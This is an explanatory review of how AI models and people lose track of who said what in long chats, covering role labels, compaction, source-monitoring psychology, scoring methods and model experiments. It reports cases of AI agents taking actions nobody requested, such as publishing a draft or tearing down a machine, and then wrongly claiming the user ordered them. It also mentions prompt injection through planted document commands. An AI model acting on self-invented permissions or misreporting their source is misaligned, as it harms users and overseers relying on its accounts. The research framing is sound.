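# Losing Track of Who Said What in Long Conversations Between People and AI

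## How a chat marks who is speaking, and how people remember it

A long conversation between a person and an AI model mixes material from the user, the model, documents, tools (programs the model can run, such as a web search) and the operator (the company or developer that set the model up for use). Misattribution is crediting a claim, an instruction or an idea to the wrong source. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed them, wrote that they were all intentional, and published the draft. When Dwyer objected, the agent replied that the instruction had come from Dwyer.

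People also lose track of who said what, and psychologists were studying these errors decades before chatbots existed. How similar the two cases are depends on what information the model and the person each have about who was speaking.

### What the model has: one stream of labelled text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Chat templates*, a developer guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains that this is still true of models trained for chat. Software converts the list of messages into a single sequence using a chat template, a fixed format that marks each stretch of text with a role label. The usual labels are "system" for standing instructions on how the model should behave, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's own messages, and "tool" for program output.

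Chat formats can differ even between models built on the same base model. Zephyr and Mistral's own chat model are both built on Mistral-7B, but Zephyr's template puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Mistral's template marks only where a user's message begins and ends, so the model's own text is whatever follows the closing mark. The markers also indicate whose message comes next. A template normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message, and if the software leaves it out, some models may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

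A short exchange about a contract might reach a model like this:

| Role label | Text under the label | Where the words came from |
|---|---|---|
| system | An instruction to answer briefly | The operator |
| user | A request to check a contract, with the contract pasted below it | The user, then whoever drafted the contract |
| assistant | A statement that the notice period is 30 days | The model, reading the contract |
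| tool | A search result that gives the notice period as 60 days | A web page |
| user | A request for a letter using "the notice period we agreed on" | The user |

The model's input does not include the right-hand column. A role label records which slot the software put a piece of text in, which often but not always matches the source. The contract has the user label because the user pasted it, although somebody else wrote it. Many systems also retrieve documents automatically and insert them into a user message, a tool result or the system message, depending on the developer's design. By the last row, no label can settle which notice period the user means, because the user never agreed to either.

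Between replies, an ordinary chat model retains nothing of the conversation except this text. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the text for each reply, runs the tools the model calls and carries out its actions. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a short-term memory buffer that keeps every turn verbatim and that the model rereads at every step.

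The input contains the conversation verbatim only while it all fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or shorten something. One way to shorten it is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier messages with a summary, usually written by a model. The labels on those messages disappear along with their words. If the summary of the contract exchange reads "notice period: 60 days", the input no longer shows whether the user, the model or a web page supplied the figure, unless the summary records it.

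A harness can also damage the record by accident. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a faulty change to Claude Code. The change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the harness clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, though the model itself was not at fault.

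Even an intact label helps only if the model uses it. Li and colleagues placed the same short text in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that only the formatting of the role differed, and then asked the model who had written it. Seven of 25 open-weight models passed the test of recognising their own messages. The standard was low, since a model only had to claim its own messages at least ten percentage points more often than it claimed anyone else's. The text stood directly before the question, so a long conversation cannot explain the failures. The setup was unusual, though, because the tested message came first and answered nothing. When the message instead followed a user's request, as in a normal chat, five of 17 models passed.

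Other cues, such as the order and style of messages, compete with the label. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave AI agents conflicting instructions and found that the Qwen 3 models tended to follow whichever came later, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models favoured the message labelled as the developer's. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction, sent first, prevailed less often in a real system message than as text with a typed label inside a user message. This comparison is confounded because the chat formats also place tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the instruction's position relative to those definitions differed too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) argues, from experiments that include a simple gardening chat, that models identify a speaker by how a passage sounds and not by its tags.

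### What people have: features and inference

Psychologists distinguish item memory, remembering a statement, from source memory, remembering who made it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the standard account of source memory, the source monitoring framework, for psychologists working on topics from eyewitness testimony to plagiarism. The framework incorporated earlier work by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, who in 1981 used the term reality monitoring for the narrower task of judging whether a memory comes from something a person perceived or something they thought or imagined.

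The framework's central claim is that a memory typically has no tag stating where it came from. According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, an event leaves features in memory, such as sights, sounds, place, time, emotions and the thoughts one was having. When some of these come back later, the person uses them to infer what kind of event would have left such a memory. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more perceptual detail and more about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more "cognitive operations", traces of the mental effort of producing something. These are only tendencies, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so the inference will sometimes be wrong even when the person does nothing unusual. Johnson and Mitchell treat accurate and inaccurate attributions as products of the same mechanism.

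Most such judgments are quick. Slower ones use other facts. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to check this way when a mistake would have serious consequences.

People also use the content of a statement to judge who said it. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, people may decide that they read something in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even with no memory of reading it. This shortcut works when sources behave as expected. In a chat, it would incline users to attribute technical sentences to the AI and opinions to themselves, regardless of who wrote them.

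*The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* suggests that people don't always store the source of a belief, even when that source was their reason for believing it. They give more weight to sources they consider reliable, but they seem to store most beliefs without a source and work out the source later if somebody asks.

In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested whether the features matter in the way the framework predicts. Their 45 participants studied familiar pairs such as "bacon and eggs". Sometimes they saw or heard both words, and sometimes only the first, so they had to supply the second themselves. Either way, they then said the pair aloud or silently. Later they saw or heard the first word and reported whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never studied the pair. Accuracy was lower for pairs presented through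 headphones than for pairs shown on a screen. The researchers had predicted this because a word spoken in one's head resembles a heard word more than a printed one. Accuracy was also lower when participants had said the pair silently rather than aloud.

When participants confused the two sources, they more often mistook a word they had come up with for one they had perceived than the reverse. Psychologists call this an externalising bias. One explanation is that people believe they would remember coming up with something themselves, so a memory with no trace of that effort seems to come from somebody else. This is known as the "it had to be you" effect.

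### When people get the source wrong

On this account, source memory suffers when the remembered features of an event are weak or when they fit more than one possible source, as happens when the sources are similar. A chat window is close to a worst case, since both parties' words appear as text on one screen, in one sitting and usually on one subject. The remaining cue is the user's memory of the effort of writing, and a user who typed two lines and read forty has little of that to draw on.

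People can start to lose track of who said what while the conversation is still going on. Someone who is doing two things at once or absorbed in their own feelings may take in a statement without connecting it to the speaker. Delay makes this worse because people forget the details they would later use to work out who said it. They are also more likely to get it wrong if they judge in a hurry.

*Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites earlier findings that poor attention during learning can harm source memory more than recognition of the item itself. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) did not find that pattern in a simplified simulation of police interviewing. They had 102 people play the interviewer and watch recordings of five witnesses to the same assault. Each witness gave four details that no other witness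 gave. Half the participants also had to write down follow-up questions while they watched. After five minutes of number puzzles, everyone answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the details and then named the witness each answer came from.

| | Watched only | Watched and wrote questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right detail (chance: 25%) | 83% | 77% |
| Named the right witness (chance: 20%) | 43% | 40% |

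The extra task lowered memory for the details, but the small drop in naming the witness was not statistically significant. This does not show that attention is unimportant for remembering sources, because performance was already poor without the extra task and had less room to fall. It may have been poor because the five witnesses were women of similar age telling nearly the same story. The gap between the two rows is the more reliable result, and it shows that people can remember what they heard and still be wrong about who said it more often than they are right.

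Participants did not reliably notice their mistakes. They marked each attribution as something they remembered, something they knew, or a guess, and they marked more than half of their wrong attributions as remembered or known. A user's sincere report of remembering that the AI said something is fairly weak evidence that it did.

Unlike someone watching five strangers on video, a chat user takes part in the conversation, which helps them remember who said what. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had pairs of students take turns producing words, and the speakers could later identify who had said what better than people who had only listened. People's memories of what they said themselves carry traces of their own effort, which helps them tell their own words from someone else's. This should help much less with telling the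 model's claims from those of a document it was summarising, because both came from outside the user.

### Where the two kinds of failure differ, and which way the errors run

A chat's input labels each message with its speaker, though the model may fail to use the label. Anyone with access to the full input can check the model's attribution against that label, provided that the harness applied the right one and has not since compacted the message away. People don't store such labels with their memories, so their attributions can only be checked against a transcript, if one exists. The term "source monitoring" is therefore an analogy when applied to a model. It fits best after compaction, when the model, like a person, has to infer a source from content.

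The errors run in four main directions:

- From model to user: the model's words pass for the user's. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, reproduces a case from Reddit in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a machine with an expensive AI processor, and then maintained that the user had given the instruction. The error also appears under controlled conditions. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a block of word pairs, some complete and some for the model to complete, and asked only afterwards where each second word had come from. Without feedback on their answers, the models were right about 38% of the words they had produced themselves, and credited the rest to the outside.
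- From user to model: the user's words pass for the model's. In the same test the models were right about 76% of the words they had been given, so they claimed roughly a quarter of them as their own. (A general leaning towards the answer "external" could produce much of the difference between the two figures.) In practice, a user might state a fixed budget of 5,000 euros, and the model might later revise "my earlier estimate" of 5,000. People can make this mistake as well, by remembering their own guess as something the AI told them.
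- From document to user: text that the user pasted, or that the software retrieved, passes for the user's own view or wish. A user pastes in an article in order to criticise it, and twenty messages later the model treats the article's thesis as the user's opinion. Attackers exploit the same confusion. They plant commands in a document, and a model that loses track of where the text came from may, as Li and colleagues note, obey those commands as though they were the user's own. The name for this attack is prompt injection.
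- From AI to oneself: a person takes the AI's idea for their own. A manager asks a chatbot for product names, forgets the list, and a month later proposes one of them in a meeting as a fresh thought. The psychological term is cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism: taking a remembered idea of someone else's for a new idea of one's own. LibreTexts' *Source Monitoring*, a textbook page, gives the example of George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" had almost the same melody as an earlier song by another composer. The judge in the copyright case ruled that Harrison had not copied it intentionally.

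In cryptomnesia, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. Garrison and colleagues measured the opposite, an externalising bias in which people attributed their own words to others. The framework allows for both, since the source people name depends on which features survive in memory. When a user rewrites an AI's suggestion, argues with it and fits it into a plan, their memory of it gains traces of their own effort, which people ordinarily take as a sign that an idea was theirs.

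## Deciding what counts as a misattribution and scoring it

Counting these errors requires a record of who first made each claim and a record of who the model or the user later said had made it. The first record should come from the transcript alone, because a coder who already knows that the model wrote "as you asked" may search the user's messages for a request and mistake something else for one.

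### Coding a transcript

Psychologists who study memory for conversation already have a suitable procedure. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, recorded 60 five-minute conversations, asked the participants to write down what they remembered and who had said it, and matched the two texts piece by piece. Adapted to a chat with an AI, the steps are:

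1. Split the transcript into claims. Include instructions, permissions and questions as well as statements of fact.
2. Find where each claim first appears in the model's input. Search pasted documents, tool results and the operator's instructions too, since the chat window may not show them.
3. Record the source: user, model, document, tool or operator. Use "joint" for a claim that two sources made together, and "cannot tell" where the record leaves the matter open.
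4. Have a second person code a random sample without seeing the first person's answers.
5. Collect every later statement about where a claim came from, such as "as you said" or "my earlier estimate", or ask the model or the user directly. Enter the results in a source confusion table, with the true source in the rows and the named source in the columns.

There is no rule for how small a claim should be. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues used the smallest pieces that carried any meaning, which averaged fewer than five words. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that such splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, and a coder could keep dividing them down to "California exists". For attribution, a coder can stop once all parts of a claim have the same source.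 For example, a coder needs to split "The notice period is 60 days and runs from delivery" if the 60 days came from a web page and the user added that the period runs from delivery.

A short reply such as "Yes, do that" means little by itself, so the coder writes down what the user approved. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's tool for extracting claims, often puts such inferred words in brackets because they are less reliable than words in the text. Claimify also sets a sentence aside if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. In one of their examples, John emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John made the point about mentorship or the writer added it. A coder who meets such a sentence should choose "cannot tell".

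Asking who first made a claim is narrower than asking what influenced it. If the model asks about length and the user answers "under 500 words", the user is the source of the limit, though the model's question prompted it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a program that links each requirement in a project to the message that introduced it and separately marks earlier messages that may have led up to it. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes how to score the influence of each earlier token on a stretch of the model's output. A high score does not identify the source, since a document can shape the wording of a point the user had already made.

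Agreement with the second coder also needs careful scoring, because raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues' two coders agreed on 90.2% of their judgments about whether a remembered detail was accurate, but kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.545. These figures imply that the coders would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance. The same problem arises when misattributions are rare. Two coders who each flagged a random 5% of statements would agree on 90.5% of all statements.

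Practice can help annotators agree. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people judge whether sentences contained factual claims. The three discussed their disagreements in two practice rounds, and their agreement, measured by a similar statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.72 by the end.

### Paraphrases, questions and reworked ideas

Brown-Schmidt and colleagues accepted any paraphrase that kept the gist, so "Oh that's dope" counted as remembering "Oh damn". That standard is too loose for instructions, because a paraphrase can keep the gist but lose a "not", a deadline or a condition. A stricter rule counts a paraphrase as the same claim only if acting on it would have the same result as acting on the original.

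Suppose a user asks, "Could the notice period be 60 days?", and the model later writes, "You said the notice period is 60 days." The model has named the right speaker but changed a question into an assertion. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for marking errors in summaries of conversations, classes this as "changed meaning" and keeps "speaker misattribution" for summaries that mix up the speakers. But the assertion first appears in the model's message, so crediting it to the user is also a misattribution. The coder should record both errors, since a check that only compared names would pass the sentence.

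Ramnath and colleagues also mark "viewpoint distortion", in which a summary reports a speaker's claim as fact. In their example, the assistant tells the user it is looking up a recipe, and the summary states that the assistant began looking one up. The summary omits the source rather than naming the wrong one, so the confusion table needs a column for "no source given".

Ideas that one party had and the other reworked are the hardest to code. If a user suggests a discount for early customers and the model turns it into "20% off the first 100 orders", labelling the whole offer "joint" would hide that the discount was the user's idea and both figures were the model's. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) made a similar division when they tested people's memory of work done with a chatbot, asking separately where the idea for each text had come from and who had written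 the wording. For longer projects, CoTrace keeps a history of who created, revised and deleted each requirement. "Joint" is still the right label when nobody can separate the contributions, for example when both parties have revised the same sentence several times.

### Changed content and lost authorship

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused errors. "Utterance effacement" is altering what someone said while presenting the altered version as faithful. "Genitive dissociation" occurs when a model loses authorship of its own words.

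The example of utterance effacement comes from a frustrating coding session. The user wrote that in some better future "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today he needed to get out of a loop. The model answered that this was "the right call today" and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". On Bensen's reading, the model turned a commitment the user had postponed into one he had rejected. The model introduced the rejection but presented it as agreement with the user, so a change of content can also produce a misattribution.

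Bensen illustrates genitive dissociation with a session in which he and a model had drafted a document together. He asked whether "we" were "really sneaking a different section into methodology". The model replied, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". By Bensen's account, both had caused the problem, but the model attributed it to him alone. A table with only "mine" and "yours" as options cannot record this error, which is one reason to include "joint".

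These examples show that such exchanges occur, but not how often. Bensen chose both from his own sessions and did all the coding himself. The second example also depends on who wrote what in many earlier turns that the quoted exchange does not include.

Bensen then showed the coding exchange to models from ten families, in 40 sessions, and asked them to rate the interaction. None identified the reversal at first, although in 16 sessions the model reported a different problem. The model later found the relevant passages on its own in 11 sessions and after they were pointed out in 21, but in eight it never fully identified them. Bensen changed the prompts along the way, and models might do better if asked to check quotations directly rather than to rate an exchange. Kim and colleagues, who use models as judges in CoTrace, found over 90% accuracy when people checked samples of its output. Automatic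 coding may therefore be good enough for a large set of transcripts if people check a sample for misattributions.

### Forgetting a claim and forgetting who made it

A person who has forgotten a claim altogether cannot say where it came from. Counting this as a misattribution would confuse item memory with source memory. Tests therefore mix in new claims that nobody made, and let people answer "nobody said this". The usual source score is conditional on recognising the claim:

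source score = correct source judgments ÷ old claims recognised

A user who recognises 80 of 100 old claims and gives the right source for 40 scores 50%. Another who recognises 50 and also gets 40 right scores 80%. The second user recognises fewer claims but attributes a larger share of them to the right source.

Tests of models need a similar separation. Ranjan and colleagues had models copy out each word they were given, and recorded copying errors separately from wrong judgments about who supplied the word. If a model writes down a different word from the one it was given, the question of who supplied the word has no clear answer.

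The conditional score has a weakness, which Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, point out: guessing still affects it. Here are invented results for a user who judged 300 claims a week after a chat:

| True source | "The AI said it" | "I said it" | "Nobody said it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (100 claims) | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| User (100 claims) | 45 | 35 | 20 |
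| Nobody (100 new claims) | 15 | 5 | 80 |

The user recognised 80 claims from each source. The conditional score is 65 out of 80 (81%) for the AI's claims and 35 out of 80 (44%) for the user's own. The bottom row shows that the user tends to guess "the AI said it", giving that answer for three out of four new claims they wrongly recognised. The higher score for the AI's claims therefore may not mean that the user remembers them much better.

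Multinomial models estimate memory and guessing separately by treating each answer as the end of a path through a few hidden steps. *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) describes a standard version. A person either recognises an old claim with certainty or doesn't recognise it. Someone who recognises it either remembers its source or guesses it. Someone who doesn't recognise it guesses whether it is old and, if they guess "old", also guesses its source.

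The following steps reproduce the invented table exactly. Of 100 claims by the AI, the user recognises 60 with certainty and remembers the source of 20. For the other 40, the user guesses the source, naming the AI 30 times. Of the 40 unrecognised claims, the user guesses that 20 are old and credits 15 of them to the AI. That makes 20 + 30 + 15 = 65 correct answers. For the user's own claims, the same memory and guessing habit give 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. Source memory is equally good for both, so the whole difference between 81% and 44% comes from guessing.

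This result assumes that people guess in the same way about recognised and unrecognised claims. Some assumption like this is needed because the full model has eight unknown probabilities and the table has only six independent numbers. The choice of assumption matters. When Cooper and colleagues fitted two differently structured models to the same memory tests, the models supported different conclusions about the effects of age and brain damage. Anyone who publishes a source score should include the full table so that others can try different assumptions.

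Guessing habits can also vary within one piece of work. Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who had forgotten the source guessed "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas but 60% for wording. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* likewise uses a multinomial model because the conditional score mixes source memory with guessing.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A simpler method will do when every claim in the test is real and the only possible answers are "mine" and "the user's". Suppose a model judges 100 of its own claims and 100 of the user's:

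| True source | "Mine" | "The user's" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 62 | 38 |
| User | 20 | 80 |

Its accuracy is (62 + 80) ÷ 200, or 71%. Ranjan and colleagues score such results with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a leaning towards one answer. The hit rate is the share of the model's own claims that it calls "mine", here 62%. The false-alarm rate is the share of the user's claims that it calls "mine", here 20%. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, where 50% is 0, 62% is about 0.31 and 20% is about −0.84. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are then:

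d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.31 − (−0.84) = 1.15

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.31 − 0.84) ≈ 0.27

A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the sources apart, and higher values mean it does so better. A positive c means the model leans towards "the user said it", and a negative c means it leans towards "mine".

One row of the table can be misleading on its own. A model that answered "the user's" every time would attribute all the user's claims correctly but have a d′ of 0. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test without feedback, most of the six models had a d′ near 0, even though average accuracy was above chance.

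The formulas need a correction when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common one adds a half to each count and one to each total, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101. This keeps the numbers finite, but d′ and c still cannot separate ability from bias if the test is too easy. In Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment, every model recognised all its own words, so both measures depended only on the false-alarm rate.

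Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. The table below compares the model above (A) with an unbiased model (B) and one equally biased in the opposite direction (C), each tested on 100 claims per source.

| Model | Own claims credited to the user | User's claims credited to itself | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 20 | 71% | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| B | 29 | 29 | 71% | 1.11 | 0 |
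| C | 20 | 38 | 71% | 1.15 | −0.27 |

Suppose the claims are permissions, such as "it is fine to delete the old backups", and the model acts on any that it attributes to the user. Model A would treat 38 of its own suggestions as the user's permission, compared with 29 for B and 20 for C. A is therefore the most dangerous of the three, even though its d′ is slightly higher than B's. C more often mistakes a real permission for its own suggestion, but this may only lead it to ask the user an unnecessary question.

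A's tendency to attribute the model's claims to the user can have a larger effect in a real conversation, where the model may make more claims than the user. If the model had made 300 claims and the user 100, then at the same error rates A would attribute 194 claims to the user, and 114 of those (59%) would be the model's.

For prohibitions, the opposite error is more dangerous. A model that mistakes the user's "do not touch the backups" for its own earlier suggestion may treat the plan as open to change, and C makes this kind of mistake almost twice as often as A. A test of whether a model is safe to act on a user's behalf should therefore score permissions and prohibitions separately and report the number of errors in each direction.

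## Testing whether a model can tell its own words from the user's

Ranjan and colleagues gave six open-weight models a task that psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people. They asked about the source of a word either immediately or after the conversation had moved on, and the models did far worse after the delay.

### The word-pair task

The model receives either a pair of related words, such as "bed" and "pillow", or a first word followed by a blank. It copies the second word if given one and otherwise generates one. It then labels the second word "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own). It also rates how closely related the two words are, and its confidence in the label on a scale from 1 to 6.

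Because the model copies the supplied words, every second word appears in one of its own messages. But the user's message contains either the word or a blank, so a model that can find that message can read the answer from it.

The task came in three versions:

- Single-turn: the model did everything in one reply, and each pair started a new conversation.
- Chained: the same steps came in four successive messages.
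- Delayed: the model worked through a whole block of pairs first. A new system message then introduced the question about sources, and the model saw only the first word of each pair.

The delayed version had a "set size" of 20 or 40 exchanges, so the longer version had only 20 word pairs and 20 questions. In half the runs, each new message began with feedback on the previous answer. There were 200 runs for every combination of model, length and feedback, and 72,000 source judgments in all.

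The models were Google's Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, a variant of each trained to work in compressed form, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

### Immediate questions and copying errors

In the single-turn and chained versions, every model identified its own words 100% of the time. This was an easy test, since the model had only just written the word. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "internal", which would raise this score by itself.

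Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% right in the single-turn version and 100% in the chained one, while Gemma 3 12B got 47.9% right in the chained version.

Some of these errors began before the question about the source. In 63.2% of cases in the single-turn version, Gemma 3 12B wrote down a different word from the one it was given. Ranjan and colleagues call this a "reading hallucination", and it was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer about the source.

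Copying errors explain only some of the misattributions. In the chained version, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 15 of 144 supplied words. The percentages imply that it called all 15 its own, along with 60 of the 129 words it had copied correctly. In the single-turn version, it attributed every correctly copied word to the right source.

The two faults need different remedies. Suppose a user writes "60 days" and the model later refers to "my figure of 30 days". If the model misread the number, a reminder about who said what will not help.

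### What happened after a delay

The averages for the delayed version, across all six models and both lengths, were:

| | Own words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models tended to answer "external". In an extreme case, the compressed variant of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Most models could barely distinguish their own words from supplied ones (d′ near 0), so their high scores on supplied words came mainly from this tendency. Copying errors were not the main cause of mistakes on supplied words, because accuracy was only 79.1% even when the models had copied the words correctly.

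A high score from Llama 3.3 is a likelier explanation for the 57.4% average than a bias towards the more frequent source, which Ranjan and colleagues suggest can help a model beat chance. Five models at 50% and one at 90% would average about 57%. The bias cannot explain the average because each run had equal numbers of own and supplied words, so favouring either source would give exactly 50%.

Llama 3.3 had an average d′ of 2.01 in the shorter version and 1.62 in the longer one. In the shorter version, which has five words from each source, a perfect run has a d′ of about 2.77 after the usual correction for perfect scores, and a run with one mistake has about 2.06. A perfect run in the longer version has about 3.38. Llama 3.3 came fairly close to the maximum in the shorter version but reached only about half the maximum in the longer one.

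The scores of the best model in the study also varied widely between runs. The standard error of 0.11 over 200 short runs implies a standard deviation of about 1.6. Since the mean was 2.01 and the maximum was 2.77, some runs must have scored below 0 to produce that spread. In those runs, the model labeled the user's words as its own more often than it did the words it had written. One correct attribution is therefore weak evidence that the same model will get the next conversation right.

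Total size did not predict success. Llama 4 is the largest of the six models but did about as well as the small ones on several measures. It uses only part of its network for each token, and Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the size of the active part matters more than total size. This is still a hypothesis because the study included only one model of this design.

### Feedback and reversed answers

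The feedback indicated whether the model's last answer was right and which source was correct. It removed the models' average bias towards answering "external", but lower accuracy on supplied words cancelled out the gains on the models' own words. It also raised the odds of a copying error to 3.7 times what they were without feedback.

Gemma 3 12B began to choose the wrong source more often than the right one. Its d′ in the shorter version was −0.95, which corresponds to roughly three right answers in ten. Guessing would average around five, so the model still had some information about the source but used it the wrong way round. Reversing its answers would have made it fairly accurate, with roughly seven in ten right.

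Repeating the source named in the last feedback message would also push a model below chance, but only to about 44% correct, because the next word in a balanced list is slightly more likely to come from the other source. Ranjan and colleagues did not look inside the model, and the cause of the reversal remains unknown.

Feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ in the shorter version to 2.28. The standard error also fell from 0.11 to 0.04, which suggests that feedback prevented many of the model's worst runs.

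### Confidence is a poor guide

When the question came immediately, models were generally more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. After a delay, this difference almost disappeared. Within the same run, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Both differences are too small to help someone reading the ratings tell right answers from wrong ones.

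Confidence ratings depended mostly on which model was answering. Llama 4 never chose the highest rating in 12,000 answers, while the compressed version of Gemma 3 27B chose the lowest rating only three times in 12,000.

Feedback improved Llama 3.3's attribution, raising its d′ to 2.28, but its confidence ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its score on a measure of that ability fell to 0.34, where 0.5 is chance. If someone picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one would have the higher rating about two times in three, counting ties as half. The low score came from comparing confidence between supplied words and the model's own. Among supplied words alone, feedback made the ratings more informative.

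A user who asks a model "Are you sure I said that?" learns little from a firm yes. Asking the model to quote the exact message and checking the quote against the transcript is better.

### How the models compare with people

The word pairs came from an earlier study of people, so the models' results can be compared with human ones. People in such studies usually score well above chance but far from perfectly. The models did as well or better when the question came immediately, and most did much worse after a delay. Ranjan and colleagues make this comparison only in general terms, because the designs and numbers of trials differed.

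The task was harder for people in at least one respect. Garrison and colleagues used 288 word pairs in their human experiment, plus new words that participants had to recognise as new. The models had at most 20 pairs and no new words, and the conversation should still have been in their input.

The models' tendency to answer "external" resembles the externalising bias in people, but the test may have encouraged it for a reason unrelated to memory. The question showed only the first word of the pair, which the user had always supplied. A model that judged that word instead of its missing partner would always answer "external". If models did this, feedback could have worked partly by clarifying the question.

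Feedback seems to help people more than it helps models. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) reported in a conference poster, *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, that feedback on accuracy made people better at identifying imagined words and at judging their own accuracy on those words. The comparison is loose because the human control group received feedback on speed, while the models' control runs had no feedback.

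### Could the models still see the word pairs?

Ranjan and colleagues ran the models through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, and left the context window at its default length. They don't report the Ollama version or the GPU memory, both of which can affect that default.

Ollama's *Context length* lists default context lengths of about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of GPU memory, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. Another Ollama help page lists a single default of 4,096. Before version 0.6.7, the default was 2,048, according to a code note by tidely in *ollama*. When a conversation is too long for the context, the software drops the oldest messages, keeps system messages where it can, and shows no warning by default, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*.

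The word pairs are the oldest messages in the delayed test. If the harness dropped them, the model would still see the instructions and the question, but it could only guess. Its d′ would be near 0, as it was for most of the models. That score would result from the fault in the harness and would not measure the model's ability to track sources.

A 4,096-token context window is unlikely to explain the results of the short runs without feedback. Judging by the prompts in the paper's supplement, each of these runs used roughly 1,500 tokens, yet most models still had a d′ near 0. Llama 4 also did much worse than Llama 3.3, although its window was probably no smaller, since it needs more GPU memory.

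The results from the long runs with feedback are less reliable. Feedback adds about a hundred tokens to each message, which could take a run of 40 exchanges past 4,096 tokens. Most models benefited less from feedback in the longer version, and lost messages could be part of the reason. These token counts are rough because the supplement abbreviates the instructions, but Ranjan and colleagues published the raw conversations, so anyone can count the tokens exactly. Repeating the test with a fixed, larger window would show whether lost messages contributed.

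Other features of the study limit what it shows about current chatbots. It tested models from 2024 and 2025. They were expected to answer each question with only a source and a confidence rating, without first quoting the earlier message or reasoning about it. The test material was single words, whereas a claim in a real conversation has a topic and a style, and often gets a reply from the other party. These cues may make the claim's source easier to identify or suggest the wrong one.

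### Questions about long conversations

Benchmarks for conversational memory use more realistic material. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories. According to *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), each history in the standard version has about 40 to 60 sessions. One type of question is about something the user said in a single session, and another is about something the assistant said.

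Recent systems differ sharply on these two types. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) tested a memory system that selects passages from the history and passes them to a Qwen 3.8 27B model. *MutMem* (2026) and *Eywa* (2026) describe two other memory systems.

| Memory system | Questions about the user's statements | Questions about the assistant's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav, October 2026 | 66 of 70 (94%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |
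| *MutMem*, August 2026 | 58 of 64 (91%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |
| *Eywa*, May 2026 | 70 of 70 (100%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |

The gap can come from the memory system. If it never stored the model's earlier advice, the model can hardly answer questions about that advice correctly. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store built from the user's words. In a small test with ten questions of each type, the top ten search results included the right material for nine questions about the user's statements but only two about the assistant's.

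A model could get a perfect score on either type of question without being able to tell the speakers apart, because the judge checks only whether the answer contains a particular fact, such as a recommendation the assistant made. To test attribution, the benchmark would have to include questions about who made a statement, or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker and check whether the model objects.

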